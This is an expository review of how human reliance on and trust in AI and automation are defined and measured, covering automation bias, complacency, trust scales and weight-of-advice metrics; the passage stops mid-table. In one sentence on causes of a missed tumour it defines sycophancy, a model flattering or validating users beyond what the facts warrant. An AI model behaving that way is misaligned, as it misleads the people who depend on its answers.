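# How human reliance on AI is defined and measured

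## What do agreement, reliance and trust in an AI system mean?

Reliance on AI is behaviour in which a person lets an AI system's output wholly or partly determine a decision or action. Engineers and psychologists studied the same behaviour in pilots using autopilots and in operators of automated plants long before AI systems began to give advice on loans, prison sentences and diagnoses. Reliance is now a subject in several fields, including human factors (the study of how people work with machines), AI research, philosophy and regulation. These fields use many of the same words, often with different meanings, and they often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) calls the state of the research "rather chaotic and unstructured".

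Agreement means only that a person's answer and an AI system's answer are the same, whatever the reason. For example, a radiologist opens a chest scan that an AI system has read as "no nodule" and signs a report with the same finding. A hospital auditor later compares a sample of signed reports with the system's readings and finds that nearly all of them match. The auditor has found agreement, but the radiologists could have reached their findings, including the few mismatches, in quite different ways.

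| The radiologist's morning | Agreement | Reliance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the scan alone, finds no nodule, and only then opens the system's reading, which is the same | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Forty scans are waiting; she doubts the system but signs its reading without a proper look | Yes | Yes | No |
| She thinks highly of the system, but it is slow to load, so she reads the scan herself | Possibly | No | Yes |
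| She measures a nodule at 8 mm, the system gives 14 mm, and she reports 11 mm | No | In part | Unknown |

Reliance depends on what the person would have done if the system's advice had been different. If the radiologist relied on the system, a different reading on the screen would have led her to sign a different report. A match between her report and the system's reading is not enough to show this. Eckhardt and colleagues note that a person's own decision may match the system's advice by coincidence, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise note that alignment with an AI system leaves open how the advice influenced anyone. Yet the survey by Eckhardt and colleagues also reports that researchers commonly count every followed recommendation as reliance. A published figure for "reliance" may therefore measure agreement instead, and readers have to check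 which one it measures.

### Trustworthiness belongs to the system

Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness to be relied on for a given task. The table has no column for it because nothing the radiologist does or feels changes it. The task is essential to this definition. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical classifier that does well on samples similar to its training data and poorly on samples with features that were rare there. Such a system might be fit for most of the radiologist's patients and unfit for a few, even though the screen and wording would be the same in both cases.

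Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a user should rely on a model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors are random, the model is useless. But suppose an explanation of the model shows users which kinds of case it usually gets right and which it usually gets wrong. They then have good grounds to follow it in some cases and ignore it in others, even though its accuracy is still 50%.

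People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. They can also trust a good system for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They describe a user who trusts a system because its interface is polished. That trust may well be right, since well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but it is still unwarranted by their definition. In principle, researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much a user trusts the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If the trust does not change, it was based on something other than the system's capability.

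### Why trust counts as an attitude

Researchers have defined trust as a belief, an intention or a behaviour, and some definitions combine these. One definition from aviation research, which Eckhardt and colleagues quote, covers both the pilot's beliefs about the automation and the pilot's behaviour. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in a widely used definition from organisational research, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that a lot of later work on AI draws on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

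Lee and See base this choice on a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The radiologist hears that the system did well at another hospital (a belief), comes to expect that it will help her (trust), and plans to use it for the afternoon's scans (an intention). She relies on it only if she then uses it. Lee and See warn that defining trust as behaviour confuses the effect of trust with the effects of other things that change behaviour, such as workload, the operator's awareness of the situation and the operator's confidence in their own skill. A behavioural definition would wrongly count the radiologist as trusting the system even if she used it only because she had forty scans waiting.

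Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the opposite case, using COMPAS, a system that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience and still base a sentence on it, because there is no alternative or because it takes some of the responsibility off the judge. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add other reasons for reliance that have little to do with trust: saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks, and curiosity about what the system can do.

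Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance, roughly reliance beyond what the system's abilities warrant, as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. That fits many cases, but not the judge or the hurried radiologist, who follow the system despite having little trust in it. A training course that made the radiologist more sceptical would not reduce the workload of forty scans.

Reliance also comes in degrees. The radiologist who moves from 8 mm to 11 mm has partly relied on the system, though her answer never matches its own. Lee and See treat reliance as switching automation on or off, but say they do so only to keep the discussion manageable.

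Lee and See's definition also includes uncertainty and vulnerability. Jacovi and colleagues treat this as a strict condition, so a person who sees no risk in depending on the system does not trust it, even if they say they do on a questionnaire. If the radiologist is already sure of her own finding, she risks nothing on the system's reading. The patient's position is different, and Jacovi and colleagues make a similar distinction for credit scoring, where the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal. An expert who inspects a system without depending on it, such as a hospital auditor who checks its readings against later biopsies, is assessing its trustworthiness without having to trust it.

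### The philosophical dispute over trust in AI

Many philosophers would object to the discussion so far because they think nobody can trust a machine. Their argument usually goes back to Baier (1986). *Trust and Antitrust* says that we trust people when we depend on their good will, and only rely on them when we depend on something else, such as their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. After somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go continue to buy there. They may count on the security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they have lost their trust. Baier writes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed but not wronged if he had slept in one day.

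Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this line of thought to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the other party will perform, whatever its motives. On the affective account, the trusted party acts out of good will towards the person who trusts. On the normative account, the trusted party has a commitment to that person and is answerable for breaking it. All three require confidence, a belief in the other party's competence, and vulnerability, and Ryan accepts that a person's relationship with an AI system can meet these conditions. The affective and normative accounts also require a suitable motive and the possibility of betrayal. He argues that AI does not meet these further conditions because it feels nothing towards its users and cannot bear responsibility. AI can therefore be trusted only on the rational account, which he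 considers a description of reliance, not trust. He argues that an employer who treats women fairly only because he fears the law may be reliable, but that his staff do not trust him.

Ryan also has a practical objection to the view of the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which held that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. If a hospital calls the AI that reads its scans trustworthy, a missed tumour starts to look like the machine's failure. Ryan wants the blame to stay with those who built the system and those who put it into use, and he does not object to trusting them.

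Feeling betrayed may be too strict a test of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later philosophical paper, points out that most of the literature dropped "let down", the middle term in Baier's sentence. A goalkeeper whose defender leaves the near post open has had his trust breached and feels let down, but it would be odd for him to feel betrayed. Ryan discusses a thought experiment by Tavani in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, though not betrayed. Ryan counts this as mere disappointment after misplaced trust, but Baier's wording groups being let down with betrayal, as a response to broken trust. Ryan can still argue that the robot lacks the motive that trust requires, which is probably the stronger part of his case.

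Like Ryan, Jacovi and colleagues start from the fact that people treat AI systems as if they had intentions, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They take Baier's "reliance" to apply to objects such as a stool, to which nobody attributes intent. (Baier's own contrast, as the shop and Kant's neighbours show, was between two ways of depending on people.) Since people do attribute intent to AI, Jacovi and colleagues think that "reliance" misses something about how people relate to it. They propose that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, which may be explicit or implied. A person trusts a system to keep a particular contract if they believe that it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A radiologist might trust a system to find nodules above a certain size but not to perform equally well for men and women. This trust does not require good will, and Jacovi and colleagues agree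 with Ryan that an AI system has no real intent. They treat trust in a system's developer as ordinary trust between people.

The contract specifies what a person trusts the system to do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) stresses, however, that a person's belief that a system will keep its contract may be unrelated to what the system can do.

*Trustworthy AI*, a response by defenders of trust in AI to their commentators, offers another reply to Ryan's side, based on ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one, and a theory on which they are all mistaken needs to explain the mistake. Ryan's explanation is that they are treating a machine as a person. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises a further reply, from the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition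 to meet one's obligations. They derive an AI system's obligations from its functions, which are what its designers built it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. On this view, good will can strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary for it.

Whether the attitude is called "trust" matters less for measurement than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Ryan could accept every observation that Lee and See make about operators and call the attitude "confidence" instead. A researcher can ask a radiologist what she expects of the system and watch what she does with its readings, whichever word is used for her expectations. The question of who is accountable for a failure is harder to set aside.

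### Three places where the cause can lie

Suppose the audit turns up a missed tumour, where the system's reading was wrong and the radiologist signed off on it. An investigator could look for the cause in the model, the person or the organisation. AI researchers' main term, sycophancy, describes the model's behaviour. It means a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. Human factors researchers focus on the person. They speak of automation bias (favouring an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement) and automation complacency (monitoring the system too little while busy with other work). Regulators focus on the organisation, which has to arrange human oversight by assigning someone who can correct or stop the system. In banking, it has to arrange effective challenge, which is critical review of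 a model by informed, independent people with the power to bring about changes.

Ibrahim and colleagues instead distinguish the model, the system around it (such as the interface and any warnings of uncertainty) and the user. Eckhardt and colleagues count four components: the AI system, the person, the interaction between them and the environment. The boundaries are not always clear. If the screen shows the system's reading before the radiologist has looked at the scan, that might be the manufacturer's design or a setting the hospital chose. Ibrahim and colleagues list a doctor following an incorrect AI diagnosis as an individual harm and a hospital introducing AI diagnostics without adequate checks as an institutional one, but the same missed tumour could involve both.

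## How do human factors researchers define and measure reliance on automation?

Much of the human factors research on reliance began with accidents. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. Lee and See cite both cases at the start of their review because a theory of reliance has to cover people who depend on a machine too much and people who refuse to depend on it.

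### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines four terms that researchers still use. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance.

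The Royal Majesty is a case of misuse, and the paper mills are a case of disuse. A hospital would commit abuse if it bought a system for reading scans and doubled every radiologist's list because it had the system. Parasuraman and Riley write that abuse tends to leave the operator with whatever work the automation does not do, and that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Their term "misuse" describes what the operator does without assigning blame. A radiologist in that hospital who signs readings without looking at the scans is therefore misusing the system, even though her employer left her little time to do anything else.

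Calling reliance excessive requires some idea of how much is appropriate, which the four definitions do not provide. Lee and See try to derive this from how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do.

### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See plot a person's trust in automation against the automation's capability. They call trust well calibrated when it equals capability, which is the diagonal of the graph. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

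Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution, which is Lee and See's term for large differences in capability producing only small differences in trust. Suppose a hospital tries three systems that read 60%, 80% and 95% of scans correctly, and a radiologist expects them to read 78%, 80% and 82% correctly. Her average expectation is close to the true average, but she barely distinguishes the worst system from the best.

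They add two kinds of specificity. With high functional specificity, a person decides how much to trust each function of a system separately, so the radiologist might trust it to find nodules but doubt its measurements of their size. With high temporal specificity, her trust adjusts to moment-to-moment changes in how well the system works. If the hospital replaces its scanner and the system starts to misread the new images, she becomes wary that week. Without this specificity, someone whose trust is well calibrated on average can still rely on a function that works poorly, or keep relying on the system after its performance drops.

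According to Lee and See, people base this trust on three kinds of information: what the automation does and has done (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). They suggest that trust with only one of these bases is fragile. An operator who knows only a system's record has little other reason to trust it when that record gets worse, whereas one who also understands the algorithm may see that the failure was confined to unusual conditions.

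Plotting data on this graph is difficult because capability and trust are usually measured in different units. A researcher can express a machine's capability as a percentage of correct answers, but a trust questionnaire usually gives a score from 1 to 7, and a score of 5 has no set equivalent as a percentage. To place a person above or below the diagonal, a researcher has to measure trust in the same unit as capability, for example by asking what percentage of the system's answers the person expects to be correct. This expectation is only part of trust as Lee and See define it.

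### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Many automated systems only monitor for problems and sound an alarm. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes two responses to them. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in his narrower sense, is taking no action or precaution while the alarm is silent. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to ignore the alarm, while missed faults should reduce reliance, because people learn to keep watching the gauges themselves.

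Suppose an alarm checks a pump 10,000 times, and the pump is overheating in 10 of those checks. The engineer can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% | 4 |

The sensitive setting catches more faults, but it sounds 109 times for 9 real faults, and an operator who has run to the pump for nothing ten times in a row may stop responding. Alarms from the strict setting are more likely to be real, but it misses more faults. Parasuraman and Riley described this problem when they wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Designers often set the threshold without considering how rare the fault is, and when a fault is rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than true ones.

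Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence turned out to be less independent than Meyer's distinction suggests. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave people aids prone to either false alarms or misses. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and did more harm to overall performance. People may notice false alarms more readily than misses and conclude that the whole system is poor, which would be a failure of functional specificity. A single rate of "following the system" mixes two behaviours that can change separately.

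### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Errors of commission and omission correspond to the two sides of Meyer's distinction. A person makes an error of commission by following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not signal it. Researchers treat both as signs of automation bias.

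Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to compare the two directly for cockpit tasks. Earlier work had counted errors only among people with an aid, so it could not show whether they would have missed the same events without one. The figures below come from Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment.

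Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, a continuous task that took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

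The aid did not announce six events and gave a false directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average in the results works out to 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

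The abstract of the published paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. That holds for the events on which the aid failed. The fuller figures, as average numbers of correct responses, give a more favourable picture of the aid:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
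| 6 on which the aid gave a false directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures by subtraction. Students without the aid received no directives, so they had no false ones to follow.)

Students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6. If they behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, its advantage would disappear once it failed on about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because they would probably be more careful with an aid that bad. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled results on many such aids and put the break-even point at about 70% reliability. An organisation that counts only the errors people make by following an aid would reject one that improves their work overall.

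Overtrust, in Lee and See's sense, does not explain these results well. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but after the flights the students estimated each figure at about 81% or 82% on average. Those estimates put them below the diagonal, among people who distrust a system, yet they followed most of the aid's false directives even though perfectly reliable gauges were on the same screen. Their mistake had less to do with how they judged the aid's average reliability than with what they did when it contradicted a gauge.

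Students' beliefs about the aid correlated with how many false directives they followed. Those who thought the aid made their responses more accurate followed more (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt it let them off-load responsibility for the task (0.66). Those who gave higher estimates of how often it issued a wrong directive followed fewer (−0.44). But the students answered these questions after flying, and anyone who had caught several false directives would naturally report more of them. The correlations therefore can't show whether suspicion made students more careful or whether careful students became suspicious because they caught more errors.

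A second experiment in Skitka's report suggests that training can reduce commission errors without reducing omission errors. It used 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each directive made a difference to either error. Students who learned beforehand about both errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six false directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. A warning about bias may help people question a directive on the screen, but when the aid misses an event, there is no directive to question.

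Professional pilots can make the same errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the crew alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

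### Complacency as a problem of attention

In the 1990s, a separate line of experiments studied complacency by having the system fail while the person was busy with something else. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 people three tasks to handle at once. Participants steered a tracking symbol and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine found and fixed engine malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

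The routine's reliability stayed at 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose routine varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engine, and the poor detection disappeared.

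The second experiment matters most for the definition because people did not become complacent when the automated task was all they had to do. Reliable automation therefore did not simply make them careless. Complacency appeared in these experiments only when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the same person's attention, which is why the usual definition mentions other work.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, connect research on complacency with research on automation bias. They argue that the two overlap because both involve paying too little attention to the raw information that would reveal the system's mistake. An operator who works with a system for hours without seeing it fail checks the gauges less often. She is then less likely to see failures that would lower her confidence in the system, so her confidence grows. As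 a result, she misses a failure that the system does not announce (an omission error) or follows a wrong recommendation (a commission error). Parasuraman and Manzey report both problems among experts as well as beginners, and conclude that practice alone does not remove complacency.

Eye tracking supports part of this account. In Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft but failed to flag one. The controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who spotted it.

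A person who sees the contradictory gauge may still decide that the computer is more likely to be right. Skitka designed further studies to distinguish this from failing to check the gauge. They gave people written scenarios that stated the reliability of the computer and the gauges side by side, so that nobody could overlook either. Parasuraman and Manzey allow for a third possibility, in which a person looks at the right gauge but does not take in the reading. A record of eye movements cannot distinguish this from a reading that the person took in and discounted, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as what the person can recall afterwards.

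### The dispute over complacency

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but explains very little. An investigator might attribute a pilot's missed warning to complacency and then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency, which only replaces one label with another. They also complained that nobody could falsify the concept and that people applied it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to break such broad concepts into specific, measurable parts.

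The charge of circularity fits many accident reports better than it fits the 1993 experiments. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the pattern of reliability and the number of tasks, rather than inferring complacency from one missed malfunction. Detection could have stayed the same, so their prediction was not circular. *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2008) defends several of the field's concepts more broadly in this way, using behavioural, physiological and questionnaire measures that are distinct from the performance the concepts are meant to explain. For example, a researcher can record eye movements without knowing whether the operator went on to miss anything. An accident investigator who has only the missed warning has no such separate measure.

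Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed signal does not show complacency, because a person with several displays to watch cannot watch them all at once and will miss some signals even with the best possible strategy. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they write, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article for safety investigators by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. To show complacency, an investigator has to work out how often the operator should have checked each display, given how often it changes and how serious a miss would be, and then show that she checked less often than that. An operator who checks more often than the optimum is too sceptical, and can do harm by neglecting everything else.

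In Skitka's experiment, for example, a gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. A student who looked at the gauges exactly once every 20 seconds would therefore miss half of the unannounced gauge events. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how much each look away from the tracking task hurts performance on it, and the percentage of missed events doesn't measure that.

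If students with the aid had made good use of it by shifting attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking, and the two groups reported equal effort. This counts somewhat against the idea that students with the aid divided their attention well, although a study of 80 students could miss a real difference.

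Other researchers have tried to calculate the optimal monitoring strategy directly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more costly way. This supports the idea of complacency with the kind of evidence Moray and Inagaki asked for. The model also implied that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, which is surprising because most people would expect a system that fails less often to need fewer checks. Different costs might well give a different optimum, and therefore a different assessment of the same participants.

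Complacency is therefore still useful as a description of behaviour measured against a stated standard, but using it to explain a single accident takes much more evidence than investigators usually have. A similar dispute arose over situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, after investigators and courts began to accuse people of having lost it. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept but argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Researchers could treat complacency the same way and ask whether the displays, tasks and staffing together leave enough attention for the automated task.

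### Scoring trust with a questionnaire

Researchers can measure trust in automation with questionnaires, which are much cheaper than flight simulators. The best-known is from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, asked participants how closely each word related to trust and to distrust, and wrote 12 statements based on the groups of words that emerged. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers commonly reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into a single score.

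The single score is one of the scale's known weaknesses. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so a person who strongly agrees with both the trust and the distrust statements gets the same middling score as a person who has no opinion. Yet the first person may rely on the system while watching it closely, and the second may never have thought about it. Scharowski and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the scale on AI systems with nearly 1,500 participants and found that it worked better when trust and distrust were scored separately.

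The scale also lists all five distrust statements first, and *Positive Bias in the "Trust in Automated Systems Survey"?* (Gutzwiller et al., 2019) found signs that this order biases the ratings towards trust. Another problem is the statement "I am familiar with the system", because people can be familiar with a system they would never rely on.

*What Does It Mean to Trust a Robot?* (Ullman and Malle, 2018) presented the first version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which distinguishes between kinds of trust. People rate how well 16 words describe a machine. The words form four groups. The reliable and capable groups measure trust in the machine's capacity, and the ethical and sincere groups measure moral trust. A later version has five groups, including transparency and benevolence. Respondents can also answer that a word does not fit the machine.

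The option to mark an item as not fitting lets people answer the questionnaire whatever their position in the philosophical dispute over whether machines can be trusted. Someone who agrees with Ryan that a machine has no motives can mark "sincere" as not fitting and still rate the machine as highly reliable. On the older scale, the same person has to choose a number for whether the system is deceptive, and a researcher cannot tell whether a low rating means "it is honest" or "the question makes no sense". However, some respondents skip items, so the average for moral trust may come from fewer people than the average for capacity, and from those more willing to answer such questions.

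### Do trust scores predict behaviour?

Even a good trust questionnaire can be a poor guide to how much people rely on a system. *The Relationship of Trust and Dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both trust and "dependence", its word for acts of reliance. On average, the correlation between the two across people was quite low, so those who trusted a system more did not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings increased about twice as fast as reliance did as reliability rose.

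Questionnaires about complacency have a similar problem. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that used a scale meant to measure people's tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught only 18.7%, though the scale's name suggests that high scorers would catch fewer. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust when a system's capability changes. Alternatively, the scale may measure a general liking for automation that has little to do with how people divide their attention.

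Trust ratings don't always match reliance, partly because people compare a system with their own ability, while a trust questionnaire covers only the system. Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control by hand or automatically. Participants tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than their own manual control. Someone who trusts the automation highly would therefore tend to leave it off if they were even more confident in themselves, and a nervous beginner might use a system they rate as mediocre.

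The specificity of the measure also matters. A score for the whole system averages over functions and moments, while each act of reliance concerns one function at one moment. The pilots who shut down an engine in the simulator after a false fire message gave a sensible answer on a questionnaire about how much weight such a message deserved. They had the same knowledge in the simulator and could have checked five other indicators.

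## How do experiments with AI advice turn reliance into a number?

Trust ratings predict behaviour only weakly, so most researchers who study AI advice count decisions instead. In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases, such as loan applications, hotel reviews that may be fake or photographs of birds, and see an AI system's recommendation for each. The researchers then compare the participants' answers with the system's, and usually with the correct answers too. They can learn more from this comparison if the participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice.

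### Answering before or after the advice

In the judge-advisor design, a person answers, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Eckhardt and colleagues trace this design to research on advice-taking, particularly Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and cognitive conflict in judge-advisor decision making*. In a radiology version, a radiologist records her finding, sees the system's reading, and then keeps or changes her finding. The researcher uses her first answer to estimate what she would have reported without the system. If she changes "no nodule" to "nodule" after the system reports a nodule, she probably relied on it.

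In the other common design, participants see the advice together with the case and give a single answer, so for any one decision the researcher can tell only whether the answer matches the advice. Participants gave an answer before seeing the advice in 36 of the 71 articles that Eckhardt and colleagues surveyed, and did not in the other 35.

Researchers can still measure the influence of advice when participants don't answer before seeing it, by comparing them with a group that gets no advice, as in Skitka's cockpit experiment. They could also show different radiologists the same scan with different readings attached. Both methods show how much the advice changed a group's answers on average, but not which of an individual radiologist's decisions it changed.

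Asking for a first answer makes the experiment less realistic because, as Eckhardt and colleagues point out, real systems mostly just present their advice and leave people to use or ignore it. Giving a first answer may also change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. A radiologist who has just recorded "no nodule" might be reluctant to take it back, or she might have looked at the scan more carefully than she would have with the system's reading already on the screen. Either effect would make her rely on the system less in the experiment than in the hospital. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, and the researcher will count those changes as reliance unless the experiment includes a group that answers twice without advice.

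In one of the surveyed articles, Elder and colleagues (2022) tried a compromise by making participants wait before the advice appeared. The wait gave participants time to form their own view, but they did not record it as a first answer.

Ten of the 71 articles used questionnaire items to measure reliance, such as "I relied on the AI suggestion in the previous task". The answers show what participants believe they did, and participants may be mistaken.

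### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. It requires only one answer from the person per case, and 29 of the 71 articles used it, more than used any other measure. The switch fraction covers only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the system's. It is the share of those cases in which the person changed to the system's answer.

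Both measures treat two answers as either the same or different, which does not suit numerical estimates. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose somebody guesses that there are 40 people in a photograph, the system's estimate is 60, and the person's final estimate is 55. The advice was 20 away from the first guess and the person moved 15 of those 20, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The radiologist who moved from 8 mm to 11 mm after the system gave 14 mm has a weight of advice of 0.5. If the only possible answers are yes and no, every disagreement scores 0 or 1, and the average is the switch fraction.

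*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute values in the formula, which removes the direction of the change. Someone who moves from 40 down to 25 after advice of 60 then also scores 0.75, although the signed formula gives −0.75. Both versions divide by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and they can produce very large values when the two numbers are close. For example, a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final estimate of 44 give a weight of 4. Researchers have to decide whether to drop or cap such cases, and that decision can change the average.

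Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it. The weight of advice also does not depend on whether the advice was accurate. The person who moved from 40 to 55 scores 0.75 whether the photograph showed 60 people or 40. Campagner and colleagues make the same criticism of the switch fraction.

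### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

The weight of advice is well suited to comparing two advisers, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used it this way in *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants made numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's future chart position, and revised them after receiving advice. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, so the quality of the advice cannot explain the difference.

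This seems to contradict an earlier finding. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes. They were less likely to choose the model than those who had not watched it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

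The two results are compatible, partly because the experiments measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's errors and then offered them an all-or-nothing choice. Logg and colleagues let people blend the advice with their own estimate, generally without showing them how well the algorithm had done. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and another person's advice a weight of 0.3 shows appreciation, but might still refuse to hand the whole decision to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and that experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

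Neither term indicates how much people should have relied on the algorithm. A person can prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's and still use too little of it if the algorithm is much more accurate than they are.

### One hundred scans

A small example shows how far the measures can differ. A radiologist and an AI system both decide whether each of 100 scans shows a nodule. Before seeing the system's readings, the radiologist is right on 70 scans, while the system is right on 80. After seeing them, she changes some of her answers where the two disagree and none where they agree.

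| First answer and advice | Scans | What she does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | Keeps her answer | 58 |
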